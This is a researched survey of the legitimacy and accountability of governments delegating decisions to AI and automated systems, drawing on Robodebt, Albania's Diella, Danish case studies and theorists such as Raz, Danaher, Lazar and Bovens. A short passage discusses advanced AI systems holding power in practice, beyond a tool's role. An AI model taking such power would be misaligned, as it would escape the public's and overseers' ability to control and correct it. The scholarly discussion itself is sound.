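# Delegating Public Authority to AI Systems: The Evidence on Legitimacy and Accountability

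## What it means to delegate public authority to an AI system

In September 2025 Albania's government gave a chatbot called Diella the rank of minister and the job of fighting corruption in public contracts. Some years earlier, Australia's government had used a computer program in its Robodebt scheme to calculate debts and send notices to people who had received benefits. Unlike Diella, the program held no office, but its output reached people as a demand for money.

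Public authority is the power of a state body to make decisions that bind people or settle their rights, duties or benefits. Agencies exercise it when they assess a tax, refuse parole, grant a building permit or stop an unemployment payment. A government delegates part of that power to a computer when the computer does some or all of the work of reaching a decision, whether by fixed rules or by a model learned from data. This is usually called automated decision-making.

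The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains rules for about 97 federal institutions, defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The definition covers tools that screen job applicants' résumés or estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Plenty of government computing falls outside it, including spam filters and chatbots that point people to the right website.

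### Five degrees of delegation

How much of a decision the system makes can vary from nothing to everything. Five degrees cover the range:

1. Title only. A government calls a chatbot a minister while officials go on awarding the contracts.
2. Advice. A program summarises a claimant's file, and an officer reads the summary before deciding whether the claimant is eligible.
3. Recommendation needing sign-off. A program proposes to refuse a benefit, and the refusal takes effect when an officer approves it.
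4. Automatic decision with review on request. A tax agency's model sets the value of a house and sends the notice, and an official looks at the case only if the owner objects.
5. Final decision. A program cancels a permit, and no official has the power to reopen the matter.

Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis use a coarser scale that distinguishes full automation, a human in the loop, and a recommender system whose suggestions an official may disregard. They also point out that keeping the official preserves discretion, which lets a decision fit the circumstances but also lets similar people receive different treatment.

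One system can work at several degrees of automation at once. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four areas of Danish administration. In three of them (sickness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation for tax), 70 to 80% of decisions went out without a public servant intervening, though the agencies were still introducing two of the three systems at the time. When a case was complex or data were missing, the system passed it to a caseworker with suggested next steps. In the fourth area, return to work after long illness, caseworkers handled every case. So it is often better to ask an agency what share of decisions falls at each degree of automation, and which ones, than to ask whether its system is automated.

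An AI system's title may also not match its power, since a system may hold an office and decide nothing, or in effect decide everything without holding one. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania promoted Diella, a state agency's chatbot, to ministerial rank. The promotion gave Diella a new title but does not establish who picks the winners of contracts.

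Even when an official formally makes the decision, a program can have more authority than the rules suggest. An officer who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Unless the officer has time and a reason to disagree, the program's proposal stands. A right to review does little for people who never learn that they have it. A program can also exercise authority early in a process. One that flags claims for fraud investigation determines whom the agency investigates, even if an official settles every penalty. Canada's directive covers such cases because it applies when a system contributes to a decision at any point in the process.

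### Fixed rules and learned models

Many of the programs that governments use to make decisions are not what most people now mean by AI. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the example of a grant that helps pensioners with their electricity bills, where a program checks eligibility by "if A, then B" logic. Sales reserves "AI" for programs that learn from data, but uses "automated decision-making" for both kinds because governments are deploying both. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, also includes both in its work plan, the *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) covers both too, because it counts any digital technology that assists a decision.

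It makes practical sense to include programs that run on fixed rules, because someone who loses a benefit loses the same amount of money whichever technique the agency used. Robodebt ran on fixed rules, and leaving out such programs would omit some of the best-documented failures.

The technique matters a great deal, however, when somebody asks for a reason. A person wrote the conditions in a fixed rule, so an official can point to the one that decided the case, such as an income limit. A learned model finds correlations in past cases and uses them to produce a score or a category, but nobody has written down why those correlations should count against this applicant. Sales argues that this "black box" problem leaves the claimant unable to tell what to challenge, and that officials may be unable to meet their duty of candour, which requires them to show the court how they reached the decision.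 Chatbots add another difficulty because the fluent justification a language model writes need not match the process that produced its answer.

Errors take different forms too. A mistake in a fixed rule affects every case the rule covers, so it can do enormous damage, but it is fairly easy to trace once noticed. A learned model gets a certain proportion of cases wrong, perhaps a higher proportion for one group than for another if the past decisions in its training data were skewed, and no single case reveals the pattern. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question. A reviewer can therefore check a fixed rule by comparing it with the statute, but needs results from many cases to check a learned model.

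Fixed rules are not always clear, though. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) observe that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. They add that even a perfectly legible rule may discriminate. For example, a program that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months may shut out women on maternity leave, and the wording of the rule would not reveal this.

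Clarity also depends on how an agency designs a system and words its letters, as two of the Danish cases show. Both systems combined fixed rules with machine learning. Farmers received subsidy decisions in letters of 10 to 15 pages, dense with text and maps, which Roehl and Crompvoets judged incomprehensible to the average recipient. The property valuation system used more than 100 data points per property, but its designers built the learned model around a comparison with 15 nearby properties so that the letter could show owners the most important differences, though few owners could follow the full calculation. A head of department told the researchers that more aggressive methods would have given higher quality, but that the agency had chosen one it could explain.

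Rystrøm and colleagues propose a finer division into five types: hand-coded systems, "glass-box" models (learned from data, but understandable to people), "black-box" models, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agentic systems, which carry out tasks over several steps. They separate two types only if the difference changes what people can do, for instance whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic, so a gain in accuracy alone does not justify a new type.

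Canada's guide includes rule-based programs that replace or assist human judgement, and excludes those that only automate calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The exclusion makes sense for an age limit, but less so for a calculation whose inputs are open to dispute, because choosing which figures to use can itself require judgement.

### Two senses of legitimacy

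Political theorists use the word "legitimacy" in two senses. Normative legitimacy means that an authority has the right to rule by moral or political standards. Perceived legitimacy means that people believe it has this right and accept its decisions. The essay *Critical Responsiveness* opens with two questions that mark this difference: why people put up with others' power over them, and whether they should.

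The second sense comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it. That faith may rest on tradition, the charisma of the rulers, or trust in the regime's legality. A benefits agency that hands its decisions to a program presumably relies on trust in legality, since people take its decision letters seriously as coming from a body acting under the law.

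Many philosophers distinguish an authority that is merely effective, because people accept its claim to rule, from one that has the right to rule. Public acceptance and the right to rule don't always coincide. For example, a majority might approve of a sentencing program that treats a minority unfairly, or the public might distrust a program that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced.

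Some theorists doubt that the split is so clean. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. Research often mixes the two approaches. In *Automating government decision-making*, Zalnieriute, Moses and Williams (2021) judge automation by the rule of law, a normative standard, which they choose because it is accepted worldwide. *Critical Responsiveness* warns against inferring legitimacy directly from opinion data, because a match between what rulers do and what the ruled prefer gives the ruled no reason to support them unless one also examines how those preferences formed. If a government's publicity persuaded citizens that its new system was impartial, their approval is weak evidence that the system deserves it.

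### Input, throughput and output

Suppose an agency's program stops a woman's sickness benefit. She might accept or reject its authority to do so on several grounds. Terms from the study of the European Union help to sort them.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, chiefly through elections, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the resulting laws and policies solve problems. In this case, input legitimacy depends on who set the condition that ended her payment. It may have been a legislature she could help elect, or a contractor who had to settle an ambiguity while turning the statute into code. Output legitimacy depends on whether the system promptly gets money to people who are ill, with few wrongful refusals.

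*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added a third term, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between input and output. It depends on how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. For the woman whose benefit was stopped, this means a letter giving reasons she can follow, a chance to correct a wrong date in her employer's records, and an official who has to answer for any mistake.

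The arguments for automation appeal to more than one kind of legitimacy. Speed and accuracy, which Sales lists among its benefits, concern output legitimacy. A good audit trail concerns throughput legitimacy, though Sales adds that it helps only where officials can understand what the system has recorded.

Schmidt also argued that the three do not trade off evenly. Strong results may make up for weak participation, and strong participation for weak results. A good process does not make the public overlook bad results, but an incompetent, biased or oppressive process undermines both participation and results. If that holds for benefits as it does for European policy, an agency cannot defend an unintelligible refusal by citing its low error rate. It may not, because Schmidt was writing about how a whole polity makes policy, and offered the asymmetry as an argument about public perceptions without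 measuring it.

Accountability is one of the ingredients of throughput. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Schmidt notes that transparency alone is not enough, because accountability also requires a specific forum to scrutinise that conduct. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but it is not accountable unless it has to answer to such a forum.

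### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what follows from a principle, and whether someone who objects to a machine's decision should also object to a clerk's, but we need cases to learn how agencies behave. A case report can document that an event happened and who took part, but a single case can't show how often such events happen. Researchers' case studies provide more detail but have the same limit. Roehl and Crompvoets drew on 60 interviews, as well as documents and observation, and still sought only tendencies that might transfer to other settings. Their study was set in Denmark, where trust in government is high.

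Official inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, so they are the best source on who knew what, and when. But governments set them up after scandals, so they provide little evidence about schemes that ran well. An audit can measure how often a system errs and whether the errors fall more heavily on one group, if the auditor has access to the data and an independent way of knowing the right answer. A field trial, in which some real cases or offices are assigned a tool and others are not, can isolate the tool's effect on decisions, but the result is specific to that tool, that place and the outcomes the researchers chose to record.

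Court rulings settle what the law requires, but usually not whether a decision was a good one. English courts, as Sales explains, ask whether the process was fair, whether the decision-maker had the power to act, and whether the outcome was within the range of reasonable responses. Courts also rule only when somebody brings a case, so the absence of a ruling against a tool is poor evidence that it is lawful. The Nuffield Foundation, in *Public law litigation in the automated state*, reports that a register kept by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making in 2025, and warns of a lack of judicial scrutiny.

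Polls and experiments provide evidence about perceived legitimacy. A poll can estimate what share of a population says it would accept a machine's decision, though the answers depend on the wording and many respondents will never knowingly have received such a decision. An experiment can show whether a single feature changes people's judgements by varying it at random, for example by telling some participants that a human refused a claim and others that a program did. But most participants are judging a hypothetical case whose outcome doesn't affect them.

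For any of these, readers need to check which type of system the researchers examined. In a sample of recent, highly cited papers on public administration and digital government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% used one type of system to motivate the research but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions more general than the system they studied could support.

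## Philosophical arguments about when such delegation is legitimate

Governments automate decisions mainly to cut costs and make them more consistent, as Erman notes in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025). Neither benefit explains what gives a government the right to decide this way. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that scholars have written at length about whether automated decisions are fair, but much less about why those who control the systems are entitled to make those decisions. When theorists raise this question, they often confuse it with whether the public accepts the decisions.

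There are five main arguments about when delegating public authority to AI systems is legitimate. One justifies delegation by its results. The other four set conditions: that people can take part in and understand decisions, that the reasons for decisions are public, that those in power can explain what they do, and that somebody authorised them to do it.

Two invented cases help compare the arguments. A benefits agency uses a learned model to decide who is too ill to work, and its output ends the disability benefit of a warehouse worker with a back injury. A city uses a model to score five bids for a new bridge and gives the contract to the highest-scoring firm. The worker has a legal right to the money if she meets the conditions, and may have nothing else to live on. No firm has a right to the bridge contract, but the city is spending public money, and its choice depends on how it weighs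 price against safety, speed and other aims.

### Better results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority should serve the people under it. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate for a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. For example, parents who want to protect a child from disease will probably do better by following a health ministry's vaccination schedule than by designing their own.

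*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, names two further elements of Raz's view. The independence condition limits authority to matters on which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a ministry that could predict which marriages would be happy would still have no authority over whom people marry. According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons behind it, so someone who accepts the directive should not keep weighing it against her own view of those reasons.

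An argument for giving authority to an accurate computer system then runs as follows:

1. An authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves.
2. On some questions, people do better by following an accurate system.
3. On some of those questions, getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself.
4. On these, the system's decisions have legitimate authority.

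This works better for the agency's staff than for the warehouse worker. A caseworker has reason to pay everyone who meets the legal conditions and nobody else. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8 in every 100 eligible claimants, while the model wrongly refuses 4 and makes no more wrongful payments than they do. A caseworker then does better at paying the right people by following the model. But the worker is not deciding whom to pay. She may have reason to support a system that divides a shared fund fairly, but that is an indirect reason to accept a refusal she believes is wrong.

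Raz also distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A model's accuracy seems to support only theoretical authority. Its output is a reason to believe that the worker can do her job, but stopping her payments also requires a legal rule about what follows if she can, and someone with the power to apply it.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, extends the appeal to results from single decisions to whole policies:

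1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should carry out the policies that do best by those values.
3. In certain areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.
4. The society should therefore give AI the power to do so.

Sætra tests this with a thought experiment in which a society discovers a "magical decision box" that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. The box does much better than human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra considers five objections to handing policy to such an AI: people need political activity, legitimacy requires participation, machines cannot be moral, people could not understand the decisions, and responsibility for them would be unclear. In Sætra's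 view, none of these defeats the argument, as long as people control the society's goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. Everyone would have the same freedom to debate the goals, but nobody would take part in working out how to reach them.

The defence depends on AI being better at policy. Sætra assumed this for the sake of argument but did not believe it of the systems of 2020. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he advised against going "all out" on technocracy.

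A more modest case for automation compares the computer with the officials it would replace. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms remove noise, or unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, and can also reduce bias. Two doctors might disagree about the worker's back, and two engineers might score the same bridge design differently. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* discusses Tal Zarsky's similar argument that limiting discretion protects minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Danaher does not fully endorse it, because programmers can introduce their own biases when they turn a task into code. Removing noise can also make an error worse overall, since a model that underrates back pain will do so for every claimant.

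The main objection to basing legitimacy on results comes from the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule, because those who must obey need a justification that they can understand and could reasonably accept. If good outcomes made decisions legitimate, then decisions should be more legitimate when the people who are better at recognising good outcomes hold most of the power, and Estlund rejects that conclusion. Danaher applies the same reasoning to computers that governments favour for their superior knowledge. The philosopher Seth Lazar agrees that competence is not enough, writing in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

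Someone who justifies delegation by its results can reply that nobody elects caseworkers or bridge engineers either. Governments appoint them for their competence, under laws that elected representatives passed, and a model could work under the same laws. This is a fair answer to the charge that an accurate benefits model amounts to dictatorship. But it depends on the laws as well as the model's accuracy, which means that accuracy alone does not create the right to decide.

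Sætra answers that people still choose the goals. That fits the worker's case fairly well, because a statute sets the conditions for her benefit, but it fits the bridge less well. Deciding how many months of delay are worth saving a million euros means choosing between goals, so a city that leaves the trade-off to a model has delegated some of its political decisions. Sætra accepts that technical issues are also political.

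### Participation and understanding

Danaher's own argument is about what people lose when they defer to systems that perform well. An "algocracy", as Danaher defines it, is a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can interact with the process. It does not require machines to seize power, and officials may still sign the decisions. The argument is short:

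1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's scope to do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the threat with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve similar goods together, so workers could find a book if they knew the arrangement. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever space is free. This saves time and reduces waste, and everyone understands its purpose, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments could adopt systems for equally good reasons and end up with procedures nobody can navigate unaided.

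Danaher argues that respect for people as equals requires that they be able to examine and criticise the factors a model uses, though not every technical detail. Knowing only that a tax agency's model picks out likely evaders would not be enough. By this standard, the warehouse worker should be able to learn that the model counted her gym membership against her, and to reply that her physiotherapist had told her to join. The city's residents should be able to learn that the model gives lower scores to firms that have never built a bridge, which protects established companies from competition.

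Danaher gives three reasons why such understanding is hard to achieve. Companies and governments keep the workings of their systems secret, to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the systems. The outputs of learned models are often difficult to interpret. And programs depend on other programs, written by different teams, so even someone who understood one of them might not understand the result.

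One objection is that people already live under decisions they neither shape nor understand. The worker probably could not follow a specialist's reading of her spinal scan, and few residents could check an engineer's calculations. Danaher replies that this dependence on experts is a compromise to be overcome if possible, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is a reason not to be complacent about experts, but it does not show that depending on a model is worse than depending on a specialist, unless the specialist can answer questions that nobody can answer about the model.

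Danaher also does not think governments should simply block these systems, since they may collect more tax, waste less energy or treat minorities more fairly. These gains have to be weighed against the loss of participation. Danaher doubts that human review alone can preserve both the gains and participation. A reviewer cannot assess an output that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts will depend on them, which leads to the rule by experts that Estlund objected to.

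Danaher also considers giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to explain official systems. Chatbots have since made such assistants common, but they can explain an agency's model only if the agency discloses enough about it. Danaher's other worry is based on chess, where teams of people and computers for a time played better than either alone. Top-ranked players were not the best partners because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. If good results require deference, an assistant may improve them without giving its user more say.

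The premise that algorithms reduce participation and understanding is not true of every system. A program with fixed rules could give the worker more of both than a caseworker's handwritten file if it showed her which condition she had failed to meet and let her correct her data.

### Public reasons

Danaher values understanding partly because people need it in order to take part. Other theorists hold that accessible reasons are part of what makes a decision legitimate, even for people who have no wish to take part. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites the political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari for the view that a decision fails a basic democratic test when the authority cannot connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way that those affected can grasp. Behind this is an idea of the philosopher Thomas Christiano: a just society must treat its members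 as equals, and must also let them see that it does. The argument can take this form:

1. An official decision is democratically legitimate only if it rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the particular case.
2. People must have access to those reasons, so that they can check whether officials are carrying out what the legislature decided.
3. A learned model classifies people by their statistical similarity to others, in ways that nobody can fully explain.
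4. A decision settled by such a model is therefore not democratically legitimate.

The complaint about statistical similarity would still apply if the model were transparent. The police may fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because owners of her model of car tend to speed. Refusing the worker her benefit because most people of her age and occupation recover within a year looks uncomfortably like fining the driver for the car she owns.

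The comparison is not perfect. A doctor who predicts that the worker will recover also relies on what happened to similar patients, and any judgement about the bridge is a prediction about work that no firm has done. A city can hardly avoid statistical reasons when it compares bids, but it can still prefer reasons about the firm itself, such as its record of late delivery, to reasons based on how firms of its size usually perform.

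Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that those who decide by algorithm must justify the outputs to the people affected, and uses the democratic ideal of public reason to determine which principles they may appeal to. Broadly, public reason limits the state to principles that reasonable people could accept despite their moral and religious disagreements. An agency could tell a worker that a benefit is for people whose condition prevents them from working, but not that hard work is good for the soul. A city could defend giving firms extra points for safety, but not for having owners who share the mayor's faith.

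A critic might say that widely shared principles can themselves be unfair, so a model could satisfy public reason and still repeat a society's prejudices. Lazar suggests that having the reasons on the public record, where people can object to them, probably matters more than whether they pass a test of acceptability.

A more basic objection is that human officials are opaque too. They may not know why they reached a decision, and the reasons they write down afterwards may be rationalisations. If legitimacy requires reasons that others can inspect, much human administration would also be illegitimate. Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what its officials were thinking. It can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave, whether they treated like cases alike and whether they had the authority to decide. This is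 a good defence of human administration, but it also supports the use of algorithms, since Lazar thinks agencies could in principle provide the same kinds of explanation for decisions made with them.

The publicity argument is also compatible with some learned models. Citizens could judge the publicly stated reasons for adopting a model even if they cannot inspect each output, provided that the bodies hearing their appeals give accessible reasons and do not themselves delegate decisions to a model. Abiri proposes similar substitutes for cases where explaining every decision is not feasible: published principles on what the system is for and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These proposals address perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people recognise an authority as rightful. Whether they also make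 the authority rightful depends on the moral argument.

### Duties to explain

Lazar gives a fuller account of why those in power owe anyone an explanation. Power over people, Lazar argues, conflicts on its face with their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. Good purposes are not enough to remove the conflict. The powerful must also use their power in the right way, and must be the right people to use it. From this Lazar argues:

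1. Governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that the right people are using it in the right way.
2. They can determine this only if those in power can explain how decisions come about.
3. Governments that decide with the help of computer systems must therefore be able to explain those decisions.

To support the first premise, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. A genuine constable's order would give you a reason to obey, but the stranger has no way to prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority but failed because it appointed them in secret.

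The explanation has to show which rules the agency applied, what data it relied on and whether it treated relevantly similar people alike. It should also show whether a correlation stood in for a cause, and whether a trivial change in the data, or the choice of another equally good model, would have reversed the result. It should identify the people who contributed to the outcome and trace their authority back to the public. It does not have to cover the model's technical workings in detail, and it can expose a failure without any look inside the model. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, where it emerged that the program had averaged people's incomes, a rule it "had no business applying".

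For Lazar, the duty is owed mainly to the whole political community. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation, based on people's interest in being able to advocate for themselves in institutions that have power over them. Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary, and the invented cases show why. An individual right would help the worker decide whether to appeal and what to say. But if the agency had wrongly given her money, she would have no reason to complain, while the public would still be entitled to know how the agency was spending the fund. The public's claim is even more prominent in the bridge case, because few firms lose and residents want to know whether the city chose honestly and sensibly.

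Many people think accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient, for example, would presumably choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has three features that government often lacks: researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share the same goal. A benefits agency under pressure to cut spending does not share the goal of a worker claiming benefits.

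Testing is often harder too. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicted a new offence, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, the city will never learn how the losing firms' bridges would have turned out. The worker's case is easier to test, because independent doctors could examine a sample of the people whom the model refused. Good results from such checks strengthen the case for tolerating some opacity.

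Lazar is less optimistic about the most capable systems, which he describes in the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) as deeply inscrutable. He finds it hard to see how they could meet even a basic publicity requirement. If a city used a large language model to compare the bids, it could publish the instructions it gave the model, but it could not offer the model's written justification as a reliable explanation of the ranking.

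### Who authorised the decision

An agency could explain every step of a decision that it had no right to make. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that some decisions are legitimate only if a person takes part in making them:

1. People must be able to trace the authority for an official decision, through an unbroken chain, back to those whom the government represents.
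2. The chain must include a person or institution that can bear responsibility, in the sense that others can punish, remove or overrule them.
3. A computer system cannot bear responsibility, however well it records and explains its outputs.
4. Some decisions need judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance, so the people who wrote the system's rules did not thereby make them.
5. A person must therefore take part in making those decisions.

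Engin and colleagues use the term "non-delegable core" for decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that depends on context. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues' claim does not depend on people being better at deciding, and they leave open how good a machine's decisions might become. They expect capable systems to make delegating these decisions more problematic, because an official finds it harder to second-guess a system that is nearly always right.

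They also reject two possible remedies. Having one AI system check another lengthens the chain, but the chain still doesn't lead to a person. A program may be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest, but these advantages improve its outputs without settling who answers for them. Their concern resembles the worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for.

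The opposing view is that a legislature may use a machine to carry out its aims, just as it may use an agency. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, shows how US administrative law might serve as a model. Congress can give power to agencies that know more than it does, as long as it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow and is explicit about major questions. Agencies must give their true reasons and let the public comment on new rules. Courts can check whether an agency followed the right process even when judges cannot assess its technical conclusions.

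Caputo argues that a legislature with a democratic mandate may delegate to experts it cannot fully supervise, because procedures limit their power. If similar procedures can limit a machine's power, the legislature may delegate to the machine too. Caputo is writing about using AI to govern AI, but the reasoning extends to other public decisions. Caputo also suggests that some matters may be unsuitable for delegation and that an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

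Engin and colleagues would answer that an agency, unlike a machine, consists of people who can bear responsibility. But the legislature's defender can reply that the minister who adopted the system can lose office if it goes wrong. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions by officials they have never met, the defender might add, so they can answer for a program's decisions too. The best response is probably that a caseworker, who stands between the minister and the claimant, can notice that the rules did not anticipate a worker's injury and can be disciplined for ignoring it. This response is persuasive where the rules leave room for judgment, but it has little force where the only question is whether someone has turned 66.

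Some theorists would also ask more of the legislature. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which draws on early modern Protestant political thought, argues that the governed must authorise algorithmic power through participation, and that representative communities should have standing to consent to, contest or refuse it. An ordinary statute on the worker's benefit might not meet that standard if it were passed without consulting disabled people.

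Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, question whether AI should be described as a means at all. They propose treating certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems hold power of their own in practice. If that is right, a legislature that thinks it is choosing a tool may be giving away more control than it realises. Holding power in practice would not give these systems a right to it, and *The Digital Gorilla* does not attribute personhood to AI.

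The welfare and procurement cases differ most here. Engin and colleagues name individual welfare determinations as decisions that may belong to the non-delegable core, and stopping the income of someone who cannot work can do harm that back pay will not repair. By their criteria, a person should decide the worker's case. A single contract award usually coerces nobody, and a court can compensate a firm that wrongly lost. Automating the purchase of office paper would therefore raise little difficulty if the law allowed it. Automating a bridge contract would be harder to justify because it involves a judgement about safety. If a program gradually steered most of a country's contracts to a few firms, no single award would reveal it. For harms that accumulate like this, Engin and colleagues require an institution that monitors the whole pattern and has the power to correct it.

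### Where the arguments agree and divide

Under all five arguments, an inaccurate system that stops benefits without a stated reason or any legal basis is illegitimate. A program that summarises a medical file for a caseworker can be legitimate under all five if the caseworker has time to read the original and the agency is open about using the program. The arguments differ on systems that have only some of the required qualities.

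If the benefits model is very accurate but nobody can explain it, Sætra's argument supports using it, provided the public sets its goals and can switch it off. Danaher, Lazar and the defenders of public reason all object. If a statute authorises a fully automatic system that works well and whose rules and evidence anyone can inspect, the system could meet Lazar's requirements and those of public reason, but Engin and colleagues would still want a person to decide the worker's case. If an official signs each refusal without being able to assess it, the signature adds a named person to the chain of authority but does not help the worker understand the refusal. Engin and colleagues do not accept this arrangement either, because they require the official to have a real ability to contest the output.

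Each argument also has at least one premise that evidence could support or undermine:

| Argument | Premise open to evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better results | The system decides more accurately than officials | Independent reassessment of a sample of decisions by each |
| Participation | Relying on algorithms leaves people less able to understand decisions and influence them | Whether claimants find and correct fewer errors after automation |
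| Public reasons | Officials' reasons are easier to inspect than a model's | Whether the reasons in decision letters match what determined the outcome |
| Duties to explain | Reasonably competent citizens can follow the explanations that agencies provide | What readers can work out from them |
| Authorisation | Officials defer more as systems become more capable | How often they overrule wrong recommendations, compared with right ones |

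No such test can show whether people have a right to understand the decisions that bind them, or whether a person must make the decision to end someone's income. Even the premise about accuracy is only partly empirical. Doctors can measure how far the worker can bend and lift, but before anyone can count the model's errors, someone has to decide how much pain a person should put up with to work.

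## Theories of accountability when a machine decides

Engin and colleagues accept that a computer system can be answerable, because people can log its outputs and inspect its logic, but they deny that it can be accountable. Whether they are right depends on what accountability requires.

Suppose a benefits agency's model has wrongly ended a warehouse worker's payments, and she wants someone to account for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), uses "actor" for the party that must explain itself and "forum" for the body that questions and judges it, such as a court or parliament.

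### What a system can and cannot supply

In Bovens's account, the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. A model has no obligations, so the actor is the agency, even though the model produced the decision. Running the model is part of the agency's conduct. Some statutes contain a deeming clause, which in law treats the computer's output as a named official's decision, even if the official has never heard of the case.

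The worker can appeal to a tribunal, complain to an ombudsman, write to her member of parliament or call a newspaper. Each of these forums applies its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor may praise the agency for cutting costs while a court finds that it ignored the statute.

Software is most useful for providing information. It can record which data it used, which version of the model was running and when, often more completely than a caseworker's file. It can also help answer some questions about a decision. For example, staff can rerun the worker's case without her gym membership to see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a caseworker's memory. But if a tribunal asks why the agency thought it acceptable to count gym membership, only people can answer.

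The forum's job is to pass judgment. Error statistics help it do this, provided someone independent can check them and the forum has a standard to compare them with.

An AI system cannot face consequences, because it has nothing to lose. The agency can retrain the model or switch it off, but Bovens distinguishes such control from accountability, which works through explanation to a forum. The consequences can be as mild as hostile questions in front of television cameras. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Officials who expect a hearing may take more care beforehand. Developers can also train a model to avoid penalties, but they choose what to penalise, so the forum still has to question them or the agency that hired them.

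The rest falls to people, who can explain different things to different forums:

| Who | What they can explain | Main forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Why the government adopted the system | Parliament | Loss of office |
| Agency | How it tested the system and handled complaints | Courts, auditors, ombudsmen | Overturned decisions, compensation |
| Vendor | How it built the model, and the model's known weaknesses | The agency, under a contract | Lost payments, damages |
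| Caseworker | What they checked in this case | Their superiors | Discipline |

The worker will usually find the vendor hardest to hold to account, because its duties are mainly to the agency. If the contract protects the model as a trade secret, the agency may know the answer to her question but be unable to share it.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Many agencies no longer have caseworkers. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two areas of Dutch government. It begins with "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials who deal directly with the public and have substantial discretion. Dutch student-grant officials once had so much discretion that they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided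 that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

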